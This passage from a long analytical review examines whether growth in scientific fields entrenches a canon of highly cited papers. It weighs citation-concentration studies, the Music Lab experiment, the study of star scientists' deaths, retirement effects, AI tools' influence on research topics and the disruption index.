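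Chu and Evans's interpretation still has some support. A scientist who finds a paper in someone else's reference list can cite it only by writing and publishing another paper, which takes months in a field of any size. A paper that reaches the top within a year has therefore probably found many of its readers in other ways, such as at conferences or in a prominent journal. But those readers may have judged it on its merits, so a fast rise does not show that social factors explain its success.

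### Field size or field age

Fields tend to grow as they get older, and their canons may settle with age whatever their size. Chu and Evans regard this as the most important rival explanation and say that they cannot rule it out directly. In the study's supplement, they estimate the effects of size and time together:

rank correlation = 0.091 × log₁₀N + 0.006 × year + a constant for each subject.

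With these constants, the regression compares each subject with itself. A tenfold increase in N adds about 0.09 to the rank correlation, roughly as much as 15 years do. The estimate for size barely changes, to 0.090, when each calendar year has its own effect in the regression.

This is much less than in the main results, where the rise from 0.25 to 0.74 over two tenfold increases in field size averages 0.245 for each. The controls therefore remove more than 60 percent of the apparent effect. Doubling a field's output would add about 0.03. The year term adds about 0.3 from 1960 to 2014, and a field would have to grow more than a thousandfold for size to add as much. Axios nevertheless reported that field size had the strongest effect.

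The regression also controls for age only in part. The constants absorb differences in when fields began, so the year term captures aging as long as every field settles at the same steady pace. But if fields both settle and grow fastest when they are young, some of the effect of age will appear as an effect of size.

Chu and Evans's best evidence that size has an effect separate from year comes from biochemistry and molecular biology, where the two have a correlation of only 0.32. They report similar citation patterns there, which is useful evidence, although it comes from one subject. None of this addresses counting noise. Leading papers collect more citations as a field grows, whatever the field's age, so noise would create an apparent effect of size even if the fields compared were exactly the same age.

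Another difficulty is that a Web of Science subject is much broader than the specialty in which most scientists work. An editorial in Physics Today raised this point about applied physics. The laser was new in 1960 and high-temperature superconductors were new in 1987, so averaging over the whole subject might create misleading correlations. But the editorial also said that the rise and fall of such topics did not seem to explain a steadily more rigid canon, and it largely accepted Chu and Evans's conclusions.

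A subject's list of most-cited papers could become steadier even if ideas turned over as quickly as before within its specialties. This could happen if the subject grew by adding specialties. The leading papers in each specialty might change often, but none would draw citations from the whole subject. Papers on a statistical method or piece of software that every specialty uses would stay at the top of the list. Chu and Evans reply that the subjects correspond closely to real journals and departments, and that a large-scale study of smaller specialties would need better methods for sorting papers.

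The database also makes some fields look as if they grew faster than they did. When the Web of Science starts to cover a journal that scientists were already reading, N rises but the burden on readers does not. Chu and Evans used the wider database, but Kozlowski and colleagues based their main analysis on journals indexed throughout their study period, because newly added journals could distort the trend.

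The supplement also tests whether individual scientists change their citation habits, but only in electrical and electronic engineering. When Chu and Evans compared authors with themselves, a tenfold increase in N raised the chance that a citation went to a top 1 percent paper by 2.1 percentage points and to a top 0.1 percent paper by 1.8 points. The chance that it went to a paper in the bottom half fell by 2.2 points. The evidence against the idea that these habits are formed in training comes from separate regressions that did not compare authors with themselves. In those, the field's current size mattered 16 to 30 times as much as its size when the author entered it.

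These shifts are small in absolute terms. The top 1 percent's share of citations rose by about 8 points as the field grew tenfold, and authors changing their habits in response to size would account for about a quarter of that rise. The shift toward the top 0.1 percent is more notable because those papers received only 1.5 percent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year.

For the top 1 percent, the passage of time had the opposite effect to field growth. In the same regression, an author's chance of citing one of these papers fell by about 0.3 points each year. Authors would therefore have become less likely overall to cite the top 1 percent unless the field grew tenfold in about seven years. It may also be hard to separate the effects of time and field size with this regression. It uses a huge number of citations, but a single field has only one size each year, which gives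 at most 55 different values.

### Proposed remedies

Chu and Evans do not recommend publishing less. They doubt that scientists would accept limits on the number of papers, fewer journals or fewer researchers. A scientist who alone published less would damage their own career and the prospects of their students and colleagues. A limit could also make things worse if scientists responded by dropping their riskiest work and keeping the safe papers that build on the canon. arXiv's new limit on submissions does not change those incentives.

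Chu and Evans suggest instead that the most prestigious journals give more space to work with weaker ties to the canon. This is probably their most practical proposal, since a few editors could start it on their own. But the editors would still depend on reviewers to recognize good unusual work, which Chu and Evans think overloaded reviewers fail to do. A clearer hierarchy of journals would also concentrate attention by design, so citations might become more unequal even if the leading papers changed more often.

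Their second proposal is for universities, especially the most prestigious, to reward fewer, deeper and more original papers. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording similarly told Axios that scientists now get papers and appreciation for doing something better, but not for doing something different. But young researchers apply to many universities at once, so even if one department stops counting papers, its applicants will keep publishing as long as the others still count them.

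Chu and Evans also call for a widely accepted measure of how far a paper departs from the canon. According to Physics Today, limits on publishing are illiberal, but scientists would be grateful for a better way to judge novelty. If the measure relied on citations, though, authors could appear more original by not citing famous papers. The last proposal, training graduate students to appreciate unfamiliar ideas, is harder to game but would take many years to affect a field.

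Even a successful reform would not settle how much unusual work a field should have. Joshua Graff Zivin, an economist quoted by Axios, says it is unclear what balance of radical and incremental research is best for society. Journals could learn something about this without much effort. An editor with more promising but unconventional submissions than space could choose among them by lottery, then compare how the accepted and rejected papers fared.

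## Other citation studies of concentration and of the age of cited work

Other researchers disagree about whether citations are becoming more or less concentrated. Most follow science as a whole over time instead of comparing large fields with small ones, so they test Chu and Evans's theory only indirectly. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count.

### Are citations narrowing or spreading?

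The current dispute dates from 2008, when the sociologist James Evans, later Chu's co-author, published a study of online journals in *Science*. He reported that as more journals and back issues went online, researchers cited newer papers and concentrated their citations on fewer of them.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) replied in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* with data on more than 27 million papers from the Web of Science. Early in the twentieth century, only 10 to 20 percent of papers received a citation within two years. By 2005, 80 percent of medical papers and 60 percent of papers in the natural sciences and engineering did. Citations also spread across a larger share of papers. In medicine, 24 percent of papers accounted for 80 percent of the citations in 1990, compared with 33 percent in 2005. But in both medicine and the natural sciences and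 engineering, citations became more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990, a large part of the period that Chu and Evans studied.

Evans measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each paper's share of the citations and adds up the results. Larivière and colleagues found that this index fell too, but it tends to fall whenever more papers receive citations. If n papers share the citations equally, the index is 1/n, or 0.01 for 100 papers and 0.0001 for 10,000. Larivière and colleagues concluded that Evans's effect was either marginal or an artifact, but they did not measure online availability. Their conclusion does not follow, because online access could have narrowed citing while some other change, such as longer reference lists, broadened it by more.

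The decline in concentration may be mostly a by-product of growth. If 1,000 papers receive 500 citations in total, at least half of the papers must go uncited, however evenly the citations are spread. When Kim and colleagues applied their resampling correction to papers from 1996 to 2014, most of the apparent decline disappeared. A real decline seemed to remain only in health research, and it ended around 2005. Overall, inequality among new papers seems to have barely changed during those years.

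Varga (2022), in *The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers*, examined the references that scientific papers made each year from 1970 to 2019 to work up to 30 years old. The proportion of papers that received at least a few citations grew rapidly from the mid-1990s. But among papers with two or more, citations became more concentrated over the period as a whole. This trend was interrupted mainly in the mid-1990s, mostly in fields close to biochemistry and genetics, and had resumed by the mid-2000s. A paper's rank two years after publication also became a better predictor of its later rank.

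Based on a simulation, Varga attributes the steadier ranks to greater inequality in citations, which widens the gaps between papers and makes chance less likely to reverse their order. That is plausible, but larger citation counts would steady the ranks even if inequality stayed the same, as in Chu and Evans's large fields. The average number of references per paper in Varga's data grew by 2.9 percent a year, enough to double in about 24 years. In Newman's model, longer reference lists also concentrate citations at the top. Both of Varga's results could therefore arise without any change in how scientists choose what to cite.

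### Why the results clash

The treatment of uncited papers matters most, because leaving them out can reverse a trend. Suppose ten papers receive 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3 citations, and ten comparable papers years later receive 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 9. The four most cited papers in the later group have three times as many citations as those in the earlier group, and the next four have one each instead of none.

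| Papers included | Gini coefficient, first group | Gini coefficient, later group |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Only those with citations | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The four new citations reduce inequality among all ten papers but increase it among the cited papers, because they add four papers to the bottom of that group. The effect is large in practice. Kozlowski and colleagues report that, excluding self-citations, 34 percent of papers published in 1980 had no citations after ten years, compared with 11 percent of those published in 2010. Varga found that including uncited papers makes the Gini coefficient fall steeply from the mid-1990s.

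Researchers also count citations in different directions. Larivière and colleagues mainly counted forward, adding up the citations that one year's papers received over the next few years. Varga, like Chu and Evans, counted backward, from the references that papers made in one year. A longer forward window gives papers more time to receive a first citation. Among natural science and engineering papers, 40 percent of those from 2005 had no citations after two years, while 27 percent of those from 2002 had none after five.

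Forward counts compare papers of the same age, so they cannot show old papers taking attention from new ones. If one paper from 1976 received half of its field's citations every year, a count of citations to papers published in 2005 would miss it. Kozlowski and colleagues nevertheless recommend forward counts as the most robust way to measure trends. In their counts, which use a two-year window, the top 1 percent of each year's papers kept about 10 percent of the citations, while the share of the top 10 percent fell from 50 to 44 percent. New papers therefore seem to share citations a little more evenly, but this does not show whether they are displacing a canon. Backward counts are better for that question, provided that researchers also correct for growth and show the results with and without uncited papers.

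Nielsen and Andersen studied a separate matter, citation inequality among scientists, using about 26 million papers by 4 million authors in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*, the most-cited 1 percent of authors increased their share of citations from 14 percent in 2000 to 21 percent in 2015, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Nielsen and Andersen did not test the causes but suggest several, including larger collaborations, short careers and funding that favors established researchers.

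Such a rise can occur without any change in which papers scientists cite. Suppose ten scientists each write one paper, and each paper receives ten citations, so citations are equal among papers and among authors. If a laboratory head is then added as a co-author of all ten papers, the papers are still equal, but the laboratory head has 100 citations and everyone else has ten. Dividing each paper's citations equally between its two authors would not remove the effect, since the laboratory head would still have half of the total. Concentration among authors could slow the spread of outsiders' ideas, as Nielsen fears, but it is not evidence of a fixed canon.

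### Growth and the persistence of older papers

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, argue most directly that growth keeps old papers among the most cited. They examined 16 disciplines from 1980 to 2019, 14 of them defined by topic labels in the open database OpenAlex and two by Web of Science journal lists. The Gini coefficient of citations rose in all 16, and the list of the 50 most-cited papers came to change less from year to year. Inequality tended to rise more in disciplines that grew faster. The most-cited papers that together receive 80 percent of a year's citations became a smaller fraction of the literature, and their average age rose by almost five years.

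The result for age may be partly an artifact, because the data include only papers published since 1980. If that cutoff also applies to the cited papers, no elite paper could be more than five years old in 1985, but one could be 39 years old in 2019, so the average age would rise even if citing habits stayed the same. The cutoff could also make the early top-50 lists look less stable, since they would contain only young papers whose citations were still changing quickly. In another analysis that avoids this problem, Houssard and colleagues followed papers through their first ten years and found that attention now takes longer to halve after its peak. They measured attention as a share of all citations in the discipline, so the growing number of citations does not explain the change.

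They also built a model to isolate the effect of growth. Each new paper makes ten references, of which on average eight go to papers that already have citations, in proportion to how many they have, and two go to randomly chosen uncited papers. A paper that nobody cites within two years drops out. The simulations with faster growth produced more citation inequality and a more stable list of most-cited papers. In this model the growth rate matters as well as the number of papers, so a field that stayed large but stopped growing might start to renew its canon, whereas Chu and Evans's theory predicts that it would not.

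Houssard and colleagues say that new papers in a fast-growing field are so numerous that each receives too few citations to compete. Under their model's rules, however, an uncited paper receives more exploratory citations when the field grows faster, because more new papers are doing the citing. The average is about 1.7 a year if output is constant and about 3.2 if output rises by 65 percent a year, the fastest growth they simulated. Something else in the model probably causes the concentration. Like Price's urns, the model also leaves out differences in merit.

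### What older references mean

Scientists have been citing older and older work for most of the past century, contrary to Evans's finding for online journals. Larrègue and Gingras extended the record to 2024 for American and British papers in natural science, engineering and medicine. From 1995 to 2024, the average reference in papers from both countries was about ten years old.

One proposed cause is that scientists are getting older. In *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (2026), Cui and colleagues compared the United States, which ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, with Britain. They concluded that the change caused American scientists to cite older literature. The difference was only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. Larrègue and Gingras found no such difference in Web of Science data. In Cui and colleagues' own OpenAlex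 data, the two countries began to diverge around 1989, before the policy changed. An aging workforce may still have some effect, but this comparison is poor evidence for it.

The average age of references can also rise because the literature is growing more slowly. Suppose a paper's chance of being cited falls by about 5 percent a year, and the number of new papers grows by 5 percent a year. The average age of a reference is then roughly

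1/(0.05 + 0.05) = 10 years.

If growth slows to 2 percent, the average rises to about 14 years, although scientists treat old work just as before. For example, Larivière and colleagues note that references became older during the two world wars, when researchers published fewer new papers. By the same reasoning, the recent surge in submissions should make references younger. If references in the fastest-growing fields keep getting older anyway, that would be much better evidence that old work continues to hold scientists' attention.

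Better search tools could also lead scientists to more old papers. They cannot explain the whole trend, which began long before online databases, but they may have changed its form. In Varga's data, the share of references to papers less than a year old began to grow in the 1990s, while interest in older papers faded more slowly. The average age of cited papers hides such changes at the two ends of the range.

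A lasting canon would also raise the average age of cited work, but references to older work should increasingly go to the same few papers. In Varga's results, the concentration of citations among papers 14 to 16 years old did not start to rise until 2000, although scientists had been citing more old work for years. Until then, they seem to have drawn on a wide range of older papers.

### Scientists who use AI tools

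New research tools could also change the range of subjects that scientists study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to detect, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

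To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second model to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 papers at random and calculated

KE = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the center of the sample. This "knowledge extent" (KE) is the distance from the center to the farthest paper. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for other papers. The median was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Citations were also more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the rest. Neither topic popularity nor funding explained where scientists used AI, but the availability of data did to a considerable extent.

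According to the paper's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63 percent. The comparison does not support that wording, because it shows only that AI papers cover less ground than an equal number of other papers, not that science covers less ground than it would without AI. Adding a narrow set of papers to the literature does not remove any topics from it, unless scientists gave up other work to write them. AI papers may also lie closer together because they describe similar methods, even when they study different things. The measure depends on the single farthest paper in each sample, so a few unusual papers can affect it. But AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure that uses the whole distribution, so outliers are probably not the full explanation.

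The career benefits are even harder to attribute to AI. Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, so prolific scientists have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 0.75 percent chance of using AI, someone with 30 papers would have a 20 percent chance of counting as an AI user, while someone with three papers would have only about a 2 percent chance. Prolific scientists would be overrepresented among AI users even if AI had no effect on their careers. AI users still had an advantage over scientists with similar early careers, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

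They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as "lonely crowds" gathering around popular topics. But the papers citing an AI paper also cover subjects that are 3.46 percent more varied. A useful method attracts users from unrelated specialties, who have little reason to cite one another, and this may partly explain the 22 percent difference.

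Most of the evidence concerns older techniques, such as image-recognition networks and support vector machines, which sort data into categories. The study's classifier detects AI use only when a title or abstract mentions it, so a scientist who used a chatbot to choose a topic or find references would usually count as a non-user. The findings for the period since 2023 are preliminary and may have little bearing on the AI agents scientists use now.

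*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that AI use is associated with greater novelty and more citations, although the result depends on how researchers use AI. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, because each paper can combine ideas in new ways while the papers as a group stay near the same subjects.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied a single AI tool, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no similar shift in early drug development so far. The increase is consistent with Hao and colleagues' finding that scientists use AI where data are plentiful, because AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. Tools that fill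 gaps in the data can lead scientists to neglected subjects, even if tools that only analyze existing data may draw them toward well-studied ones.

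## Experiments and natural experiments on attention

Hill and Stein could estimate AlphaFold's effect because its release supplied new data for some proteins but not others. Studies of field size have had no comparable event. Large fields differ from small ones in too many other ways for a correlation to isolate the effect of growth. Researchers also cannot run the direct experiment, which would require adding thousands of papers to half of a set of identical fields.

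Nobody can run an experiment that changes the size of a scientific field. But growth might entrench old work by making scientists rely more on popularity or defer more to eminent colleagues, and researchers have tested some of these habits separately. None of their studies varies field size, so the results can show that a habit exists and how strong it is, but not whether it gets stronger as a field grows.

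### Music Lab: the same songs in separate worlds

Citation records show only one history, so nobody can see how the same papers would have done with different early luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by using a music website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 visitors, mostly young Americans, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

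The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else entered one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the most downloaded songs were at the top of the page. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the detailed results for visitors who could see the counts:

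| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, which had a Gini coefficient of only 0.19 in the second run. Position on the page may explain some of the difference between the runs, since people tend to click on whatever is at the top. A scientist who sorts search results by citations faces the same combination of popularity and position.

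Visible counts also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured the unpredictability of song i as

uᵢ = the average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k,

where mᵢⱼ is the song's share of downloads in world j. A song with 2 percent of the downloads in one world and 6 percent in another would have a difference of 4 points for that pair. Two groups of 700 people would differ a little by chance even if nobody influenced anyone. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and measured the differences between them. The worlds differed from one another by more than the halves did. Chu and Evans's rank correlations lack a comparable correction for chance.

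The songs that the independent group judged best rarely did badly, and those it judged worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. This is much stronger evidence for cumulative advantage than citation records can provide. Traag's alternative explanation, that better work attracts more attention every year, cannot account for the same song succeeding in one world and failing in another.

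*Leading the Herd astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers showed visitors false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, so an early lead can sustain itself even when it is unearned.

Songs are a limited stand-in for papers. Downloads were free, and the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, according to *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability*. Scientists usually know their subject, and a reference has to fit the argument of a paper that reviewers will read. These differences suggest popularity matters less in science. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, where critics and the media add to it, and prizes and prestigious journals may also strengthen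 it in science.

All the songs in Music Lab also started at the same time. The experiment therefore shows how a few works can become more popular than others that started on equal terms, which is relevant to concentration. It provides much less evidence about turnover, because no new song had to compete with one that had been famous for 20 years.

A third run gives a hint about overload. Its 2,930 participants were older and more international, and those who could see the counts listened to 7.2 songs on average, compared with 3.5 in the second run. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but a song's success seemed to vary less between worlds. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept appealing songs from going unnoticed. If so, luck may have more influence on which papers succeed when scientists can read only a small part of their field's output. But only two worlds in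 this run had visible counts, so the estimate of how much success varied comes from a single pair, and the participants differed from the second run's in other ways, such as age. Offering some visitors 48 songs and others 480 would test Chu and Evans's overload mechanism more directly.

### When star scientists die

Scientists may also defer to people, regardless of how often their papers are cited. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They selected 12,935 elite scientists based on funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about 41 percent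 died suddenly.

Azoulay and colleagues then defined the stars' subfields. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find the papers closest to it in content. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts but ignores citations and co-authorship. They counted each resulting set of papers as a subfield. The 3,076 subfields had an average of 76 papers each when the star died.

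They matched these with 31,142 subfields of 5,809 stars who were still alive. The two stars' original papers had to come from the same journal and year and have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the stars' ages could differ by no more than five years. For example, one match for a 1998 paper in *Science* by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was a paper on hepatitis C from the same journal and year. The comparison subfields averaged 77 papers, almost the same as the subfields of stars who had died, although the matching did not use subfield size.

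Comparing changes in the two groups is called a difference-in-differences design. It matters here because activity declined in both groups after the year of death. Suppose papers by other scientists fell from 4.0 to 3.5 a year in the comparison subfields but only from 4.0 to 3.8 in those that lost a star. The subfields that lost a star would then have about 8.6 percent more of these papers than they would otherwise have had (3.8/3.5 ≈ 1.086).

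Azoulay and colleagues found an effect of that size for scientists who had never written a paper with the star. Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent, and within five years the increase among non-collaborators was large enough to make up for this loss. The increase was small in absolute terms. Non-collaborators published about 3.3 papers a year in the average subfield, so they added roughly one extra paper every three and a half years.

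The additional papers were unusually well cited:

| Long-run citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| 25th to 50th percentile | +1% |
| 50th to 75th percentile | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

Only the changes above the 75th percentile are statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the growth came from newcomers to the subfield, and little came from the star's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14 percent, while the number that cited at least some of it did not rise. Even so, Azoulay and colleagues conclude from the disruption index that the new papers did not radically displace earlier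 work.

Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure had itself deterred these outsiders. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and by only 4 percent, which could be chance, after the deaths of the others. The stars had little direct control over funding or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on a panel reviewing grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals.

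Some subfields stayed closed even after losing a very eminent star. Non-collaborators' output rose by 7 percent where the papers were close together in content, compared with 22 percent in looser subfields. It did not rise at all where more of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels. These comparisons are only suggestive, because how tightly knit a subfield is isn't random, though the timing of a death may be close to it.

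The study identifies a cause of entrenchment other than cumulative advantage. A star's papers keep their citations after the star dies, so if citation counts alone kept newcomers out, a death should make no difference. Overload is also an unlikely explanation, because the total number of papers in the subfields barely changed. Deterrence is one possible explanation. Another is that outsiders entered because they no longer expected the star's laboratory to make discoveries first. Funding may also have contributed, since grants supporting the non-collaborators' papers rose by 12 percent.

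It is similarly unclear whether collaborators suffered from losing a patron or a source of ideas. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, found that high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators whose work was intellectually close to the star's. This suggests that losing a source of ideas mattered.

The 38 percent increase in top papers does not mean that science as a whole gained that much, because the newcomers published no more papers in total than before and so were shifting effort from other subjects. The subfields were also tiny compared with the subjects that Chu and Evans studied, some of which publish tens of thousands of papers a year. A person who can overshadow an area with 76 papers probably could not overshadow a field as large as electrical engineering.

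### Older scientists and the end of mandatory retirement

The star deaths provide little evidence that longer careers slow a field down by giving eminent scientists more time to hold back newcomers. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for older ones. Older stars may already have become less of an obstacle by the time they died.

Cui and colleagues compared American and British references to test the effect of the 1994 change, which ended compulsory retirement at 70 in US universities. A strength of the comparison is that scientists in both countries cite much the same international literature, so changes in its growth should affect them about equally. But the difference was small, about 0.3 years, and Larrègue and Gingras object that the study measured scientists' ages only indirectly, by the time since their first publication, and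 that its ten-year window hid the long-term rise in the age of references.

The effect also seems too large for the proposed cause. In an earlier paper, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), Cui, Wu and Evans found that scientists' references become about one month older with each year of their careers. At that rate, a difference of 0.3 years would require the average American author to have gained three or four years of experience relative to British authors by 1999. If nobody had entered or left American science after 1994, its scientists' average experience would have risen by only five years, and the new rule directly affected only professors near 70.

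Older scientists could have a wider influence than this calculation allows. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, a University of Chicago summary of the research, writes that senior scientists may influence what is cited by their co-authors and by researchers whose work they review. Late retirement can also leave fewer jobs for young scientists. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018) simulated this in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering*. In their simulation, late retirement accounted for more than half of the rise in professors' average age and reduced hiring by about 20 percent. But these effects would build up slowly, so they probably could not have produced a difference of 0.3 years by 1998.

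Larrègue and Gingras add that France, Germany and Switzerland still require professors to retire, yet by Cui and colleagues' measure, papers from those countries are no more disruptive than American ones. This argument is weak because those countries differ from the United States in many other ways. There is no clear break in the American data after 1994, which is a better reason to doubt the effect.

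Even a convincing effect on the average age of references would not show that older scientists ignore new work. Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, found that senior authors cited a higher share of older foundational works but generally kept up with recent research as well as their junior colleagues. Scientists in an aging field might therefore cite its canon more while still noticing new papers. However, the study covered only core journals, and older scientists who had lost touch may have been publishing elsewhere.

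Cui, Wu and Evans also found that new topics appeared more slowly in fields with a larger proportion of scientists who had been publishing for 20 years or more. The aging usually came before the slowdown, but that does not establish that it was the cause, since young scientists may avoid a field if they can see it running out of promising questions. If aging does slow a field, rapid growth should at first have the opposite effect to the one Chu and Evans predict, because a field that recruits quickly has many young members. Its canon might start to settle only when recruitment slows, even if the number of papers each year stays high.

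### References chosen by language models

Language models may influence what scientists cite regardless of anyone's age or reputation. In Liu and colleagues' test, the models tended to choose more highly cited works than the human authors did. Both chose references for the same papers, so differences between fields cannot explain the result.

The test does not show that the models were responding to popularity itself. Famous papers appear more often in the text used to train the models, and this exposure may explain the result. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a design like Music Lab's, giving models the same abstracts with randomly assigned citation counts and checking whether the counts change the models' choices.

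The effect on a field would also depend on how often authors accept a model's suggestions. Suppose 10 percent of the references that authors choose on their own go to the field's top papers, compared with 20 percent of those that come from models. If a quarter of all references came from models, the top papers' share would rise to 12.5 percent. The narrower range of topics that Hao and colleagues found in research using AI is a separate issue.

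Models could also concentrate attention differently from download counts. In Music Lab, different songs became popular in different worlds because early visitors happened to make different choices. Scientists who rely on the same few models may receive similar suggestions. The same papers would then tend to succeed everywhere, so citations could become both more concentrated and more predictable.

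## The disruption index and its reported decline in papers and patents

A paper can attract many citations because it replaces earlier work or because it makes earlier work more useful. Citation counts cannot separate the two cases. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, proposed a way to separate them for patents by checking what else later inventors cite when they cite a patent. Other researchers later applied this measure, now usually called the disruption index, to scientific papers.

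### How the index works

To score a paper, researchers find every later paper that cites it or any of its references, and sort these into three groups. Nᵢ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. The index is

CD = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper (Nᵢ), two cite it along with at least one of its references (Nⱼ), and 12 cite only the references (Nₖ). The score is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. It would be 1 if all 20 had cited only the new paper, as if that paper had made its predecessors obsolete, and −1 if all 20 had cited both. A score near zero can mean that Nᵢ and Nⱼ are about equal, or that Nₖ is much larger than either.

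Nₖ is meant to lower the score of a paper whose predecessors are still cited without it. If 92 later papers cited only the references, instead of 12, the score in the example would fall from 0.2 to 0.04. But Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, point out that Nₖ raises negative scores. If two papers cited only the new work and six cited both it and its references, the same increase in Nₖ would raise the score from −0.2 to −0.04, making the paper look less consolidating because more papers had cited its references without citing it.

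Most studies calculate the index from citations in the first five years after publication and call it CD5. A fixed window gives old and new work the same amount of time to be cited. Funk and Owen-Smith chose five years because most patents reach their yearly peak of citations by then, but some scores change a lot afterwards. The score of the patent for PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, rose from 0.16 after five years to 0.37 by 2010.

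*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) gives a CD5 of 0.62 for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, and −0.22 for Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons. Both papers describe Nobel-winning work, and both received more than 100 citations within five years. Watson and Crick's double helix replaced earlier models such as Pauling's triple helix, so later authors had little reason to cite those models. The formula implies that between 62 and 81 percent of the later papers it counts cited Watson and Crick without citing any of their references. Kohn and Sham turned existing theorems into a practical method, and later authors often cited the theorems as well.

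A negative score is therefore not a sign of poor work. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, found that 21 percent of 511 Nobel-winning papers had negative scores. The prize-winners were much more common than ordinary papers at both ends of the scale and rarer near zero. Lin and colleagues conclude that a score's distance from zero helps to identify major advances, while its sign shows whether they displaced earlier work or developed it. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, note that researchers still disagree about how valid the index is.

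### From patents to papers

Funk and Owen-Smith scored 2.9 million US patents granted between 1977 and 2005. The scores had almost no correlation with citation counts (0.03), so the index at least measures something different.

They also examined individual patents, including Columbia University's patent on inserting foreign genes into cells. By 2010, 339 later patents had cited it. Only one of these also cited its predecessors, and another 14 patents cited the predecessors alone. The score was therefore (338 − 1)/(338 + 1 + 14), or 0.95.

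Monsanto's patent on a soybean that tolerates the company's weedkiller was at the other extreme, with a score of −0.85. All 150 patents that cited it also cited at least one of its predecessors. Citations to those predecessors rose from 2.4 to 15.3 per patent per year after Monsanto received the patent. *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation* (2012), an early version of the work, called this effect "amplification."

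The index did less well with an early Kodak patent for a digital camera, which scored only 0.06 although digital photography nearly ended the use of film. Funk and Owen-Smith suggest that no single patent covered the change. Leibel and Bornmann describe another possible reason, from a study of "dual technologies". Digital photography displaced chemical photography but built on electronics, and one number cannot record both effects.

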